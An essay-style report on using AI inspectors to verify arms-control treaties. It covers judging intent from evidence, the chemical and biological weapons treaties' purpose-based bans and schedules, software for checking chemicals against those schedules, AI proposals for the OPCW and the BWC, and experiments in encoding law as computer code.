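On this evidence, an AI inspector could judge intent from the traces that people pursuing a goal leave in what they build, buy and write. An inspector with access to confidential records can see these traces. If they remain equally good evidence of a forbidden purpose after the parties have written them into a rule, the inspector can report that purpose whenever it finds them.

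The claim that intent leaves traces is mostly true of large projects, which need plans and budgets. The whaling case also suggests a way to find those traces, which is to assume the stated aim is true and look for choices it doesn't explain. If a laboratory says it is training a model to repair power-station software, its data should include corrected programs as well as attacks, and its tests should check whether the repaired programs still run. That aim wouldn't explain rewarding the model for avoiding detection or training it on control software that only a rival country uses. But the early work of repairers and attackers may leave identical traces. Some projects also have no settled purpose, because the ministry is waiting to see what the model can do.

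An inspector can miss traces that lie outside the places they are allowed to search. Some of the evidence about whale meat came from parliament, where the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency said the Antarctic programme was needed for a "stable supply" of it. An inspector restricted to the research files would have missed that statement, just as one inside a data centre would miss an army's plans for the finished model. The Court could also question Japan and draw conclusions from a poor answer. For an inspector to do the same, the treaty would have to require each laboratory to file its aims and the reasons for its main design choices before work begins.

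The weakest assumption is that signs of intent stay reliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects are secretly building weapons, and a sign appears in 80% of the weapons projects and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 40 weapons projects and 95 honest ones, so about 30% of the flagged projects are building weapons. Once the sign becomes a published criterion, the weapons builders learn to avoid it, and it appears in only 20% of their projects, while the honest projects stay the same. The sign now flags 10 weapons projects and the same 95 honest ones, so fewer than 10% of the flagged projects are building weapons, and the inspector misses 40 of the 50 weapons projects.

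Japan's next Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A, shows how a party can adapt to a judgment. The Fisheries Agency of Japan published a list matching the Court's criticisms with features of the new plan, including a study of non-lethal methods and "clear grounds" for the sample size. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the whaling, wrote that it had designed the programme around the judgment's "seven elements". But an expert panel of the whaling commission found too little information in the proposal for a full review, according to The Conversation's *Killing whales for science*.

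Some of the changes were real, including a cut in the yearly target from 850 minke whales to 333. The new target was still higher than the fleet's catch in 2010–11 or 2012–13. No court decided whether the new programme passed the test, because in 2015 Japan excluded disputes over marine wildlife from the Court's jurisdiction. The programme ended in 2019, when Japan left the commission.

A sign of intent is more likely to remain reliable if a violator can't fake it without giving up some of what it hoped to gain. A whaling programme can produce a study of alternatives to killing whales with a little paperwork, but if it lowers its catch target, it gets fewer whales. A data-centre treaty could require laboratories to report every software flaw their models find to the software's maker within 30 days. A firm that repairs software would lose little by complying, whereas a state collecting flaws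 for attacks would lose the use of each one as users installed the repair. The inspector could compare the models' logs with the reports, without having to judge intent. The rule would still treat some honest laboratories as violators, such as one that finds a flaw in its own country's air-defence software and has good reason not to tell a foreign supplier.

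## Activities with both permitted and prohibited uses

The chemical and biological weapons treaties ban materials according to their intended use, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. It allows waterworks to disinfect drinking water with chlorine while prohibiting the gas as a weapon, which is how the German army used it at Ypres in 1915. For most materials, an inspector therefore can't tell from their identity alone whether a state has broken either treaty.

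### Bans that depend on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty, and the text on its website adds the condition "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

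The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar clause. It bars states from developing or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease, according to a summary by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

A ban on a list of named substances would have hurt industry, because manufacturers need many poisonous chemicals. Phosgene, for example, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A list would also have gone out of date. The wording of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers a new microbe designed in 2026, which a list written in 1972 could not have named.

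The condition about quantities lets an inspector find a violation without proving what anyone intended. Doctors inject botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in doses of a few billionths of a gram, so a state that stored a kilogram could not explain it as medicine. The judges in the whaling case reasoned similarly about sample sizes. Quantity is weaker evidence for living germs, because a laboratory can grow a large culture from a single vial.

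Both treaties also ban equipment designed for using these weapons. When Switzerland joined the biological treaty, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment this covered, since hardly any equipment is useful only for germ warfare. The United States objected that a state should not make such decisions alone. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the United States took the ban to cover items whose design shows they could have no use other than the prohibited one, or items intended to be capable of that use. The guide adds that few items would meet this test.

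### The chemical treaty's three schedules

The chemical treaty also contains three lists of chemicals, called schedules. *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) explains that the schedules exist to support inspections and declarations (the reports that states must make about their chemical plants), not to define what the treaty bans.

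| Schedule | Contents | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons and close relatives, with little or no civilian use | Sarin | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals and precursors that industry uses in modest amounts | BZ, a drug that armies once tested for disabling soldiers | States declare plants that handle more than a set amount, from 1 kg to 1 tonne depending on the chemical |
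| 3 | Dangerous chemicals and precursors that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |

The one-tonne limit is a bright-line rule. A state that held two tonnes of sarin would break the treaty whatever its purpose, and an inspector with accurate stock records could report it. Most entries in Schedules 2 and 3 only determine what states have to declare, and the general purpose criterion covers everything else.

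### How software checks a chemical against the lists

Comparing the name on a customs form with the names on a list misses many matches. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) shows eleven names for one controlled alcohol, and each of its chemical variants has its own registry number. Some schedule entries are even harder to match because they cover a whole family of chemicals, defined by a fixed molecular skeleton and the groups of atoms that may be attached to it. The first entry in Schedule 1 covers more than two million chemicals.

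Costanzi and his collaborators built the NCCT, a prototype that compares molecular structures instead of names. It works in five steps:

1. The user enters a chemical's name, registry number or structural code.
2. The program converts this into a molecular structure.
3. It standardises the structure, so that variants of the same chemical look alike.
4. It compares the result with every individual chemical and every family on the lists.
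5. It displays the entries that match.

In simplified form, the test for a family *F* with skeleton *S* is

*x* belongs to *F* if *x* contains *S* and *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) ∈ *A*<sub>*i*</sub> for every position *i*

Here *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the group of atoms that chemical *x* has at position *i*, and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of groups that the entry allows there. One entry in Schedule 2 allows any of four groups at each of two interchangeable positions. That makes ten molecules, four with identical groups and six with different ones. Chemists have recorded 84 members of this family, because each molecule can also exist as various salts and isotopic versions.

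Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines some chemicals by family. A family's definition settles whether a chemical belongs even if nobody has made it yet, which a list of individual names can't do. This makes a family close to the closed concepts that Waismann found in mathematics. The Australia Group, a forum of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls, names each precursor on its list separately so that customs officers without chemistry training can use it. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared 25 tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor that belonged to a Schedule 2 family but was missing from the Australia Group's list.

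In 2022 tests, the NCCT could match chemicals quickly but couldn't pick out the relevant name from a customs form. It also failed to convert some names into structures, so testers had to look those chemicals up in other databases. A program has to report such a failure as "unknown", because if it reported "not on the list", a smuggler could get a shipment through by giving the chemical an unusual name. Costanzi has since written a free public web application, CMF-CW, with its own software for handling structures. According to American University, where he teaches, the application checks chemicals against the treaty's schedules, the Australia Group's list and a list of military chemicals from the Wassenaar Arrangement, another export-control group.

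Language models have been less dependable at this kind of work. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) reports that public AI assistants often misclassify a product when given the export laws, the control lists and a technical description. The assistants lose track of layered conditions and exceptions, so they flag harmless items and miss controlled ones. Newer models may do better. Some companies instead use an AI tool to ask the engineer who knows the product a series of questions, and leave the final classification to their compliance staff.

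Even a perfect list check establishes only whether a chemical is on a list. It does not account for purpose, quantity or context, any of which can change whether an activity is permitted, as these invented cases show.

| Case | List check | Chemical weapon under the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| A declared defence laboratory keeps 10 g of sarin to test gas masks | On Schedule 1 | No |
| The same laboratory keeps 500 kg of sarin to test gas masks | On Schedule 1 | Yes, because testing masks doesn't require that much |
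| A waterworks stores 20 tonnes of chlorine | On no schedule | No |
| An air force drops a cylinder of chlorine on a town | On no schedule | Yes |

In a real case similar to the chlorine attack, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqib in 2018.

### A nerve agent missing from the schedules

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Costanzi and colleagues point out that the agent was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. It was still a chemical weapon, because the treaty's general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical made to poison people.

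In late 2019 the treaty's members agreed by consensus to add four entries to Schedule 1, two of which cover large families of Novichoks. The change took effect in June 2020. For the treaty's first 23 years, even a perfect list checker would have reported these Novichoks as unlisted, although the treaty already banned states from making them as weapons. An AI inspector that treated "not on the list" as "no violation" would have cleared a laboratory that made them for that purpose.

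The Australia Group soon added 24 precursors of these agents to its own list, each by name. It can act faster than the treaty's members because it is much smaller and its members mostly agree. But an entry in its list normally includes a registry number, and a chemical that nobody has reported making doesn't have one, so the list's format tends to leave out new chemicals.

### Sedatives as police weapons

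The Chemical Weapons Convention lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control" among its permitted purposes, so police may use tear gas. The text that NTI reproduces also forbids using riot control agents "as a method of warfare", so whether a canister of tear gas is lawful depends on how it is used.

The treaty doesn't define law enforcement, and governments have disagreed about whether police may use anything stronger than tear gas. In October 2002, armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces filled the building with an aerosol of anaesthetics related to fentanyl before storming it. About 130 hostages died, most from the aerosol.

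On a broad reading of the treaty, "including" introduces riot control as one example of law enforcement, so police may use other chemicals in suitable types and quantities. Supporters can point out that some states execute prisoners by lethal injection, which the drafters did not set out to ban. On a narrow reading, police may use only riot control agents against people they are trying to subdue. The treaty defines these agents as chemicals not listed in its schedules whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. The narrow reading prevents an army from developing and stockpiling sedative weapons and calling them police equipment, which seems to me the stronger consideration in a disarmament treaty.

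An inspector who finds anaesthetic grenades in a police armoury might establish the chemical, the quantity and what the police intend to use them for, and still not know whether to report a violation, because there is a dispute about which purposes the treaty permits.

In December 2021 the treaty's members voted to adopt an understanding that police use of aerosols that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception. The understanding is precise enough to encode, but Russia voted against it, so it has the same weakness as the whaling resolutions that Japan had not supported. An inspector that applied it to Russia would be taking a side on whether the vote settled what the treaty means.

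### What the OPCW's advisers want from AI

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) gives the advice of 15 specialists who spent a year studying how the organisation should use AI. They focused more on declarations than on verdicts. Roughly 90 states send declarations, in six languages, ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and staff type in the figures from their declarations.

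The advisers recommend a system that turns declarations into machine-readable text, translates them, extracts the figures and stores them in a searchable database. Experts would check and approve each record. The system would follow the IAEA's "as-declared" principle of keeping a state's submission exactly as written, including typing errors. This matters for inspection because a program that changed a state's figure of 1,000 kg to a more likely 100 kg could erase either a clerical mistake or a sign of an undeclared stockpile.

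With the figures in one database, software could look for anomalies, such as an export that doesn't match the buyer's declared import. Suppose one state declares that it sold 40 tonnes of a chemical and its customer declares that it bought 25. The other 15 tonnes may have gone to a weapons programme, or a shipment may have left in December and arrived in January, so the two states counted it in different years. Software can find the mismatch, but someone has to ask the two governments what caused it.

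The advisers insist that experts keep final authority over interpretation and over what a finding means for verification. They also want records that show whether an error came from the AI system or from a person. They suggest a pilot with a small set of declarations before any wider use. This division of labour exposes little additional confidential information, because OPCW staff already read declarations under strict confidentiality rules.

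The group also proposes a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI to make chemical weapons. One is acquiring toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". Software can search purchase records for the chemicals, but a reviewer has to decide whether the context is legitimate, which depends on the chemicals' intended purpose, as the treaty's prohibition does.

### The American plan for biological weapons

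The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation like the OPCW and no inspectors. Members spent years negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the protocol, uses square brackets to mark wording that delegations had not agreed on, including parts of the definition of a biological weapon. Delegations also disagreed about whether definitions belonged in the main text or an annex.

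On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a longtime observer of the convention's meetings, reports that the United States submitted no working paper and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. A US under secretary of state listed uses for AI such as helping states fill in reports, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he didn't mention AI in his closing remarks on the subject.

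By March 2026, Smith and colleagues judged that AI verification had not moved beyond exploratory discussion among the convention's members. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists AI, but not the bioweapons plan, among the main issues in the president's next speech to the General Assembly, in September 2026. Members are still negotiating ways to strengthen the convention more generally. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), they had five negotiating days left after their August session to finish their recommendations before a review conference in 2027. On 7 December 2026, the UN secretary-general told them that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

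Supporters of using AI to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention mostly want it to assist human analysts, not issue automated verdicts. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a voluntary one-year pilot in which an AI system would compare states' reports with public information such as budgets, patents and scientific papers. If a laboratory that normally publishes a lot suddenly stopped, the system would flag the change and a human analyst would investigate. States could then raise the matter through the convention's existing consultation procedure, and the accused state would receive the reasons and have time to reply. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, 2026) also calls for purpose-built systems that others can audit, with people making the important judgements about compliance.

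Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, values the proposal more for its politics than its technology. The United States had resisted verification for over two decades, and Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Fluegel wanted diplomats to use this interest to win American support for other improvements to the convention. He warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already passing, and events since then suggest that he was right.

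The first technical objection to the plan is that few of the reports are public. In 2025, 113 of the treaty's 189 members submitted reports, but 74 restricted access to them. That left public reports from 39 states, or about one in five members. A system that relied on public information would have the most data on the most open states, and would probably flag them more often than states that publish nothing.

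Better data still wouldn't reveal the purpose of biological research. Smith and colleagues note that peaceful and forbidden research often look the same, since a team making a vaccine and a team making a weapon may grow the same microbe with the same equipment. The convention also has no agreed procedure for challenging a machine's findings, so they expect that using AI in compliance decisions could make disputes worse.

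AI companies already face a version of this problem when they check how people use their models. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* describes how Anthropic tried to judge whether users' biological research was harmful. The company considered technical facts, such as whether a user was working with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, along with the user's country, the credibility of their institution and whether they were hiding their identity. In one case, its model Claude gave a user information partly because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, which is a normal step in making some vaccines.

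Such signs may be reasonable for a company deciding whom to serve, but they work poorly for a treaty. Member states would be unlikely to accept an inspector that treated the same experiment as more suspicious in one country than in another. A government could also place a secret weapons programme in a respected institute, where the researchers would have good credentials and no need to hide their identities.

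## Writing legal rules as computer code

Software can check a chemical against a treaty's schedules because chemists have defined each family of molecules exactly. Legislators seldom define their terms that exactly, but researchers have been turning statutes into programs since the early 1980s. They have had to settle questions that the legislators left open, and different programmers have chosen different answers.

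### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In 1983 a group at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The Act was new, so no court rulings complicated its meaning. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, explain that each rule in such a program has the form

*A* if *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> and … and *B*<sub>*n*</sub>

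where *A* is a conclusion and each *B* is a condition. The Act's first section, for example, becomes a rule that *x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom on date *y*, the Act was in force on date *y*, and *x* had a parent who was a citizen or settled in the country on that date. The program replaces each defined term with its definition until only undefined terms remain, then asks the user for the facts.

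Some of those undefined terms, such as "good character", are vague. The group's program assumed that vague conditions were met and stated them in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." An AI inspector with a one-bit output couldn't include such a condition.

The programmers had to revise early rules as they reached later sections. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate when its parents marry, and under section 50 a man is the father only of his legitimate children. Whether a man counts as a parent can therefore change over time, so the programmers had to add a date to every rule that mentioned parents.

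They also had to supply a date that the Act left out. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", but doesn't state when the baby becomes a citizen. Because nobody knows exactly when a foundling was born, the group used the day someone found the baby instead of the obvious choice, the date of birth. Programmers made this decision rather than Parliament, although it was sensible and probably harmless.

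Prolog also assumes that a statement is false if the program can't prove it true, which is known as negation as failure. This suits "unless the contrary is shown", because the Act itself makes the result depend on a lack of proof. The assumption is riskier elsewhere, such as when the program treats people as still being citizens unless its data show that they have given up their citizenship. It would be wrong about someone whose renunciation form had been lost. COHUBICOL, a European research project on law and computing, notes that avoiding the assumption would have required a more powerful but less efficient logic. The group thought the assumption safe where the Act lists every case in which a condition holds.

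Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they had expected and could usually tell which reading the drafters intended. But they had chosen an unusually self-contained law that depends mostly on births, dates and parentage.

### Leith's objection

In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), Philip Leith argued that the clear legal rules programmers claim to encode are a fiction. Legal sources support several readings and have unwritten exceptions, and judges can reshape them. A programmer who writes "*A* if *B*" has therefore already interpreted the law. Leith recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* that The Guardian covered the argument and that the journal which published his paper distanced itself from it.

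Marek Sergot later described this kind of program as a rendering of one chosen, unambiguous interpretation. In doing so he conceded Leith's main point, but encoding isn't necessarily a mistake. An office that handles thousands of citizenship claims has to adopt some interpretation, and critics can examine one written as code more easily than one that exists only in staff habits. Leith's objection is strongest when nobody with authority chose the interpretation, or when people treat the program as the law itself.

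### Rules that exceptions can defeat

Statutes usually state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others. A programmer using basic Prolog has to add each exception to the general rule as another "and not", so the code soon stops resembling the statute. Defeasible deontic logic lets the programmer write the rule and its exceptions separately. It is "deontic" because it deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" because a stronger rule can override a weaker one.

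*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an Australian telecommunications code that restricts when a company may close a customer's complaint. One rule forbids closing any complaint. Another, which the programmer ranks higher, permits it if the customer agrees. To reach a conclusion, the program must find a rule that supports it and applies to the facts, then show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. If two conflicting rules apply and nobody has ranked them, the program draws neither conclusion.

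Designers of languages for French law have also tried to keep code close to the text. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language that follows the French tax code clause by clause. In Catala, which Denis Merigoux and two colleagues presented in 2021, programmers write each piece of code directly beneath the legal passage it encodes, so that a lawyer can check the two together. They attach exceptions to general rules, and a program stops with an error if two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority. For an inspector, an error is safer than a definite verdict, because the parties can see that they have left something undecided.

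### Encoding one short rule

Suppose that a treaty contains these invented clauses:

> 1. A Party shall report each training run that uses attack code or military data and more than 1,000 chips.
> 2. A Party need not report safety tests.
> 3. A Party shall report all training for its armed forces.
> 4. Reports are due within 10 days of the end of a run.

A programmer might encode them as follows. The letters mark choices that the text did not make.

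```
RULE 1     IF   (run uses attack code OR run uses military data)   [A]
           AND  run uses more than 1,000 chips
           THEN party must report run

RULE 2     IF   run is a safety test
           THEN party need not report run

RULE 3     IF   run is for the armed forces
           THEN party must report run

UNKNOWNS   Treat any fact missing from the records as false        [B]

PRIORITY   Rule 3 beats Rule 2, and Rule 2 beats Rule 1            [C]

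DEADLINE   Midnight UTC at the end of the 10th calendar day
           after the day on which the run ended                    [D]

VIOLATION  IF   party must report run
           AND  deadline has passed
           AND  no report arrived by the deadline
```

| Choice | Other reasonable reading | Case in which the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| A. The 1,000-chip condition applies to attack code as well as military data | It applies only to military data | A party doesn't report a run that used attack code on 200 chips. The program finds no violation, but the other reading makes it one. |
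| B. Missing facts are false | Missing facts are unknown, and the inspector refers the case to the parties | The records of a large unreported run on attack code don't show whether it was a safety test. The program reports a violation instead of referring the case. |
| C. The duty to report military training outranks the exemption for safety tests | The exemption outranks the duty | An army tests the safety of its own model and doesn't report it. The program reports a violation, but the other reading allows it. |
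| D. The parties count whole calendar days | They count exactly 240 hours | A run ends at 18:00 UTC on 1 March, and the report arrives at 20:00 on 11 March. The program accepts it, but the other reading makes it two hours late. |

With Choice B, the programmer also decides in one line of code who bears the burden of proof, which negotiators would normally argue about for weeks. The program reports no violation if the records don't show attack code, but it reports one if they don't show that a run was a safety test. A state that controls its own records could therefore avoid being found in violation by deleting evidence of attack code, while an honest laboratory could be found in violation because it kept poor notes.

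Leaving out the ranking in choice C wouldn't avoid the problem. A program using defeasible deontic logic would then reach no conclusion about whether the army had to report its safety test. The violation rule applies only if there is a duty to report, so the program would not find a violation.

Both states can at least see the four choices before they sign. Sergot and colleagues similarly argued for using logic while drafting laws, and in January 1984 they showed their program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act.

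### Fifty-two programmers and one car journey

A speed limit looks much easier to encode than a reporting duty, because the program only has to compare two numbers. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, tested this in an experiment. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, gave 52 programmers the recording and the speed limits along the route, and had each write a program to issue tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks.

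Some students had to implement the letter of the law, others had to implement its intent, and a third group received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

An invented example shows how programs given the same data and speed limit can produce such a range. Suppose a car in a 50 mph zone records speeds of 49, 51, 52, 50, 51, 58, 57 and 49. A program that treats each reading above 50 as an offence issues five tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as an offence issues two. Adding a 5 mph tolerance to the second program reduces its count to one, and a 10 mph tolerance reduces it to none.

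The spread shows how much a phrase like "the letter of the law" leaves open, but it doesn't measure how much programmers disagree when given the same task, because part of it came from the different instructions. The recording also contained cases that a police officer would probably ignore, such as the car exceeding the limit on hills while its cruise control was set to the limit. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

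Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would be lenient and would miss most offences. Enforcing every breach can therefore make a law harsher even if its text stays the same. They propose that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep human judgement in another. Some red-light cameras already allow some leniency by ignoring cars that enter the junction in the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds after the light changes. Arms control has had such allowances too, including the "whoops" clause for slight breaches of the nuclear test limit. If the parties expect leniency, an inspector's program needs an exact figure for it, or the program will flag every breach.

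### How far trained coders agree

The West Point students had no legal training. In late 2020 an Australian research team gave a harder task to three legally trained assistants who had encoded laws together before. Each encoded sections of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. They first defined "atoms", basic true-or-false statements such as "the work is a literary work", and then combined the atoms into rules. In the first week they worked without speaking to each other. They then spent two hours agreeing on a list of the main atoms before encoding different sections in the second week.

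Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, compare those results with their own experiment on the same Act. They trained two groups of four law students in Dhaka to build atoms from the grammar of each sentence. Researchers monitored the students while they encoded the first sections, then left them to encode others on their own.

| Experiment and conditions | Identical atoms | Identical rules | Matching rules after manual adjustment |
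|---|---|---|---|
| Australian coders, working alone | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Australian coders, after agreeing on atoms | 58% | 1% | 39% |
| Dhaka groups, trained but unmonitored | 47% | 18% | 38% |
| Dhaka groups, trained and monitored | 89% | 87% | 97% |

The low figures for identical rules exaggerate the disagreement between coders. One coder might write "if *A* or *B*, then *C*", while another expresses the same meaning as two rules, "if *A*, then *C*" and "if *B*, then *C*". The last column allows for some of these differences. The Australian researchers tidied names and grammar and repaired faulty rules, while Bhuiyan and colleagues matched rules they judged to have the same meaning.

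Other differences were about the law. The Copyright Act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether someone has copied a work fairly for research or study. One of the three Australian coders encoded these matters as plain statements, without the obligation to consider them. Another treated "research or study" as a single atom, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

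Monitoring may explain much of the improvement that Bhuiyan and colleagues credit to their method. Their groups matched on 87% of rules while researchers supervised them, but on only 18% afterwards, despite having the same training and more practice. The later sections were mostly exceptions for fair dealing, which may be harder to encode, so the loss of supervision may not account for the whole drop. The results are still consistent with agreement depending on having someone present to settle doubts as they arise. Rival parties to a treaty would first have to agree on who should do this.

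Neither experiment measured how often the finished programs would reach different verdicts on the same facts, which matters more to an inspected state than whether the code looks alike. Programs can also agree and still be wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched 15 teams turn a section of American bankruptcy law into an advice tool. Six teams paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student, and the rest had only computer scientists. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice the errors. If treaty programmers made the same mistake, the inspector would accuse parties of violations for conduct that the treaty allows.

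Encoding time is a smaller obstacle for a treaty than for a national legal system. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day, which is one reason researchers want language models to help. At that rate, a ten-page treaty would take two or three days, so the two governments could each have a team encode it separately and then examine every case where the programs disagreed.

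### Governments that publish rules as code

Rules as code is the practice of drafting or publishing legal rules in a form that computers can execute. The OECD promoted the idea in its 2020 report *Cracking the Code*. According to COHUBICOL, the report presented it as a fundamental change in how governments make, apply and revise rules. On this view, programmers should work with the people drafting a law instead of encoding it after it has passed.

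In 2018 a New Zealand government team of policy officials, lawyers and programmers tried reworking existing laws on property-tax rebates and holiday pay as computer code. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales published a coded version of a regulation on raffles, bingo and similar games. Australian researchers have also encoded traffic rules, parts of the building code and rules on consumer data.

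The Netherlands uses encoded rules on a larger scale. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) describes 95 hand-built models behind a government website where people check whether they need a permit for work that affects the environment. One model uses four yes-or-no answers to determine whether someone planning a wind turbine has to notify the authorities. The duty applies only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than 2 metres across, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea.

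About 90% of the rules in these models test a single condition, which helps explain why the models work well enough for daily use. But the website's task is also easier than an inspector's, because it relies on answers from applicants who want correct advice and so have no reason to lie about details such as rotor size.

Since July 2018, Danish ministries have had to consider whether each new bill is "digital-ready". The policy favours simple rules, objective criteria and terms that match data the government already holds, so that software can decide cases in whole or in part. Officials can still use their judgement where a case needs it. Under such a policy, a hypothetical travel grant for patients with "a serious need for transport" might become a grant for anyone who lives more than 12 km from a clinic. Software could decide eligibility from an address, but a patient who lives 11 km away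 and can't walk would get nothing.

Treaty negotiators could agree only to clauses that an inspector can apply. Encoding the treaty would then lose little of its meaning, because the negotiators would have given up the parts that are harder to encode before signing. They would at least know what they had given up, which they might not if a programmer simplified the treaty later. But if two states can agree only on vague wording, insisting on measurable criteria could leave them with no treaty.

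### What legal force the code should have

Governments and scholars disagree about what should happen when a program's output conflicts with the legal text it encodes. The most cautious view is that the program is an illustration with no legal force. This view has a constitutional basis in Australia, where only courts can conclusively settle what a statute means. Australian courts also don't answer hypothetical questions, so programmers can't ask a judge to approve their reading beforehand.

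People may rely on code even when it is called an illustration. At the conference Robohub covered, the law professor Harry Surden gave the example of TurboTax, a popular American tax program. Its designers made many judgements about tax law, and the tax authority accepts the results more or less without question. An inspector's verdicts could gain the same practical force, especially if secrecy prevents anyone else from examining the evidence.

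A government could instead make the code official but subordinate to the legal text, so that people may rely on it until a court finds that the two conflict. This gives users some certainty and leaves a way to correct mistakes, but it depends on having a court. If two states have no agreed judge, each can accept the program's verdicts when they are favourable and appeal to the text when they aren't. The states would need to name an arbitrator and decide whether a verdict stands while the arbitrator reviews it.

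The strongest status would make the code and the text equally authoritative, like the English and French versions of Canadian statutes. When one version is ambiguous and the other is clear, Canadian courts generally prefer the clear meaning if it fits both. Under this approach, the code would prevail in most disputes despite its formally equal status, because a program always specifies one result even where the text is vague. In the training-run example, the scope of "and" is unclear in the text, but the brackets in the code make it certain.

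*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal instruments that software would evaluate each time an AI agent acts, using the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Such instruments would need constant updating, since an unchanged program can become wrong when a court reinterprets a word. A treaty whose code was as authoritative as its text would also need its code updated whenever the parties amended the text or found a bug. If a programmer had typed "fewer than 1,000 chips" instead of "more than", the mistake would be part of the agreement until both states approved a correction.

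## Language models that turn law into code

Encoding law by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. A model is much faster, but it also makes choices that a human programmer would otherwise make, such as which parts of a sentence an "or" connects, and its output may not note them.

### Splitting, prompting and checking

Most of these projects follow a similar procedure, which Horner and colleagues applied to the complaint-handling rules in the Australian telecommunications code. One model split the text into short passages, because an article can run to five pages and models overlook details in long texts. The researchers then gave a model each passage, along with three worked examples and step-by-step instructions. The model had to name the basic true-or-false statements, arrange them into if-then rules, and mark each conclusion as an obligation, a permission or a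 prohibition. Finally, the researchers checked that the rules were valid code and compared them with rules that experts had written by hand.

The experts wrote 52 rules. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 57, of which 36 fully matched an expert rule, so it recovered 69% of the experts' rules. Newer models would probably score higher, but the score is hard to interpret because, as Horner and colleagues acknowledge, the experts' version was only one interpretation of the code. For example, the code requires a company to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timetable or asks for urgent treatment. The experts encoded only the first condition. Some models encoded both, and their extra rules counted as mistakes.

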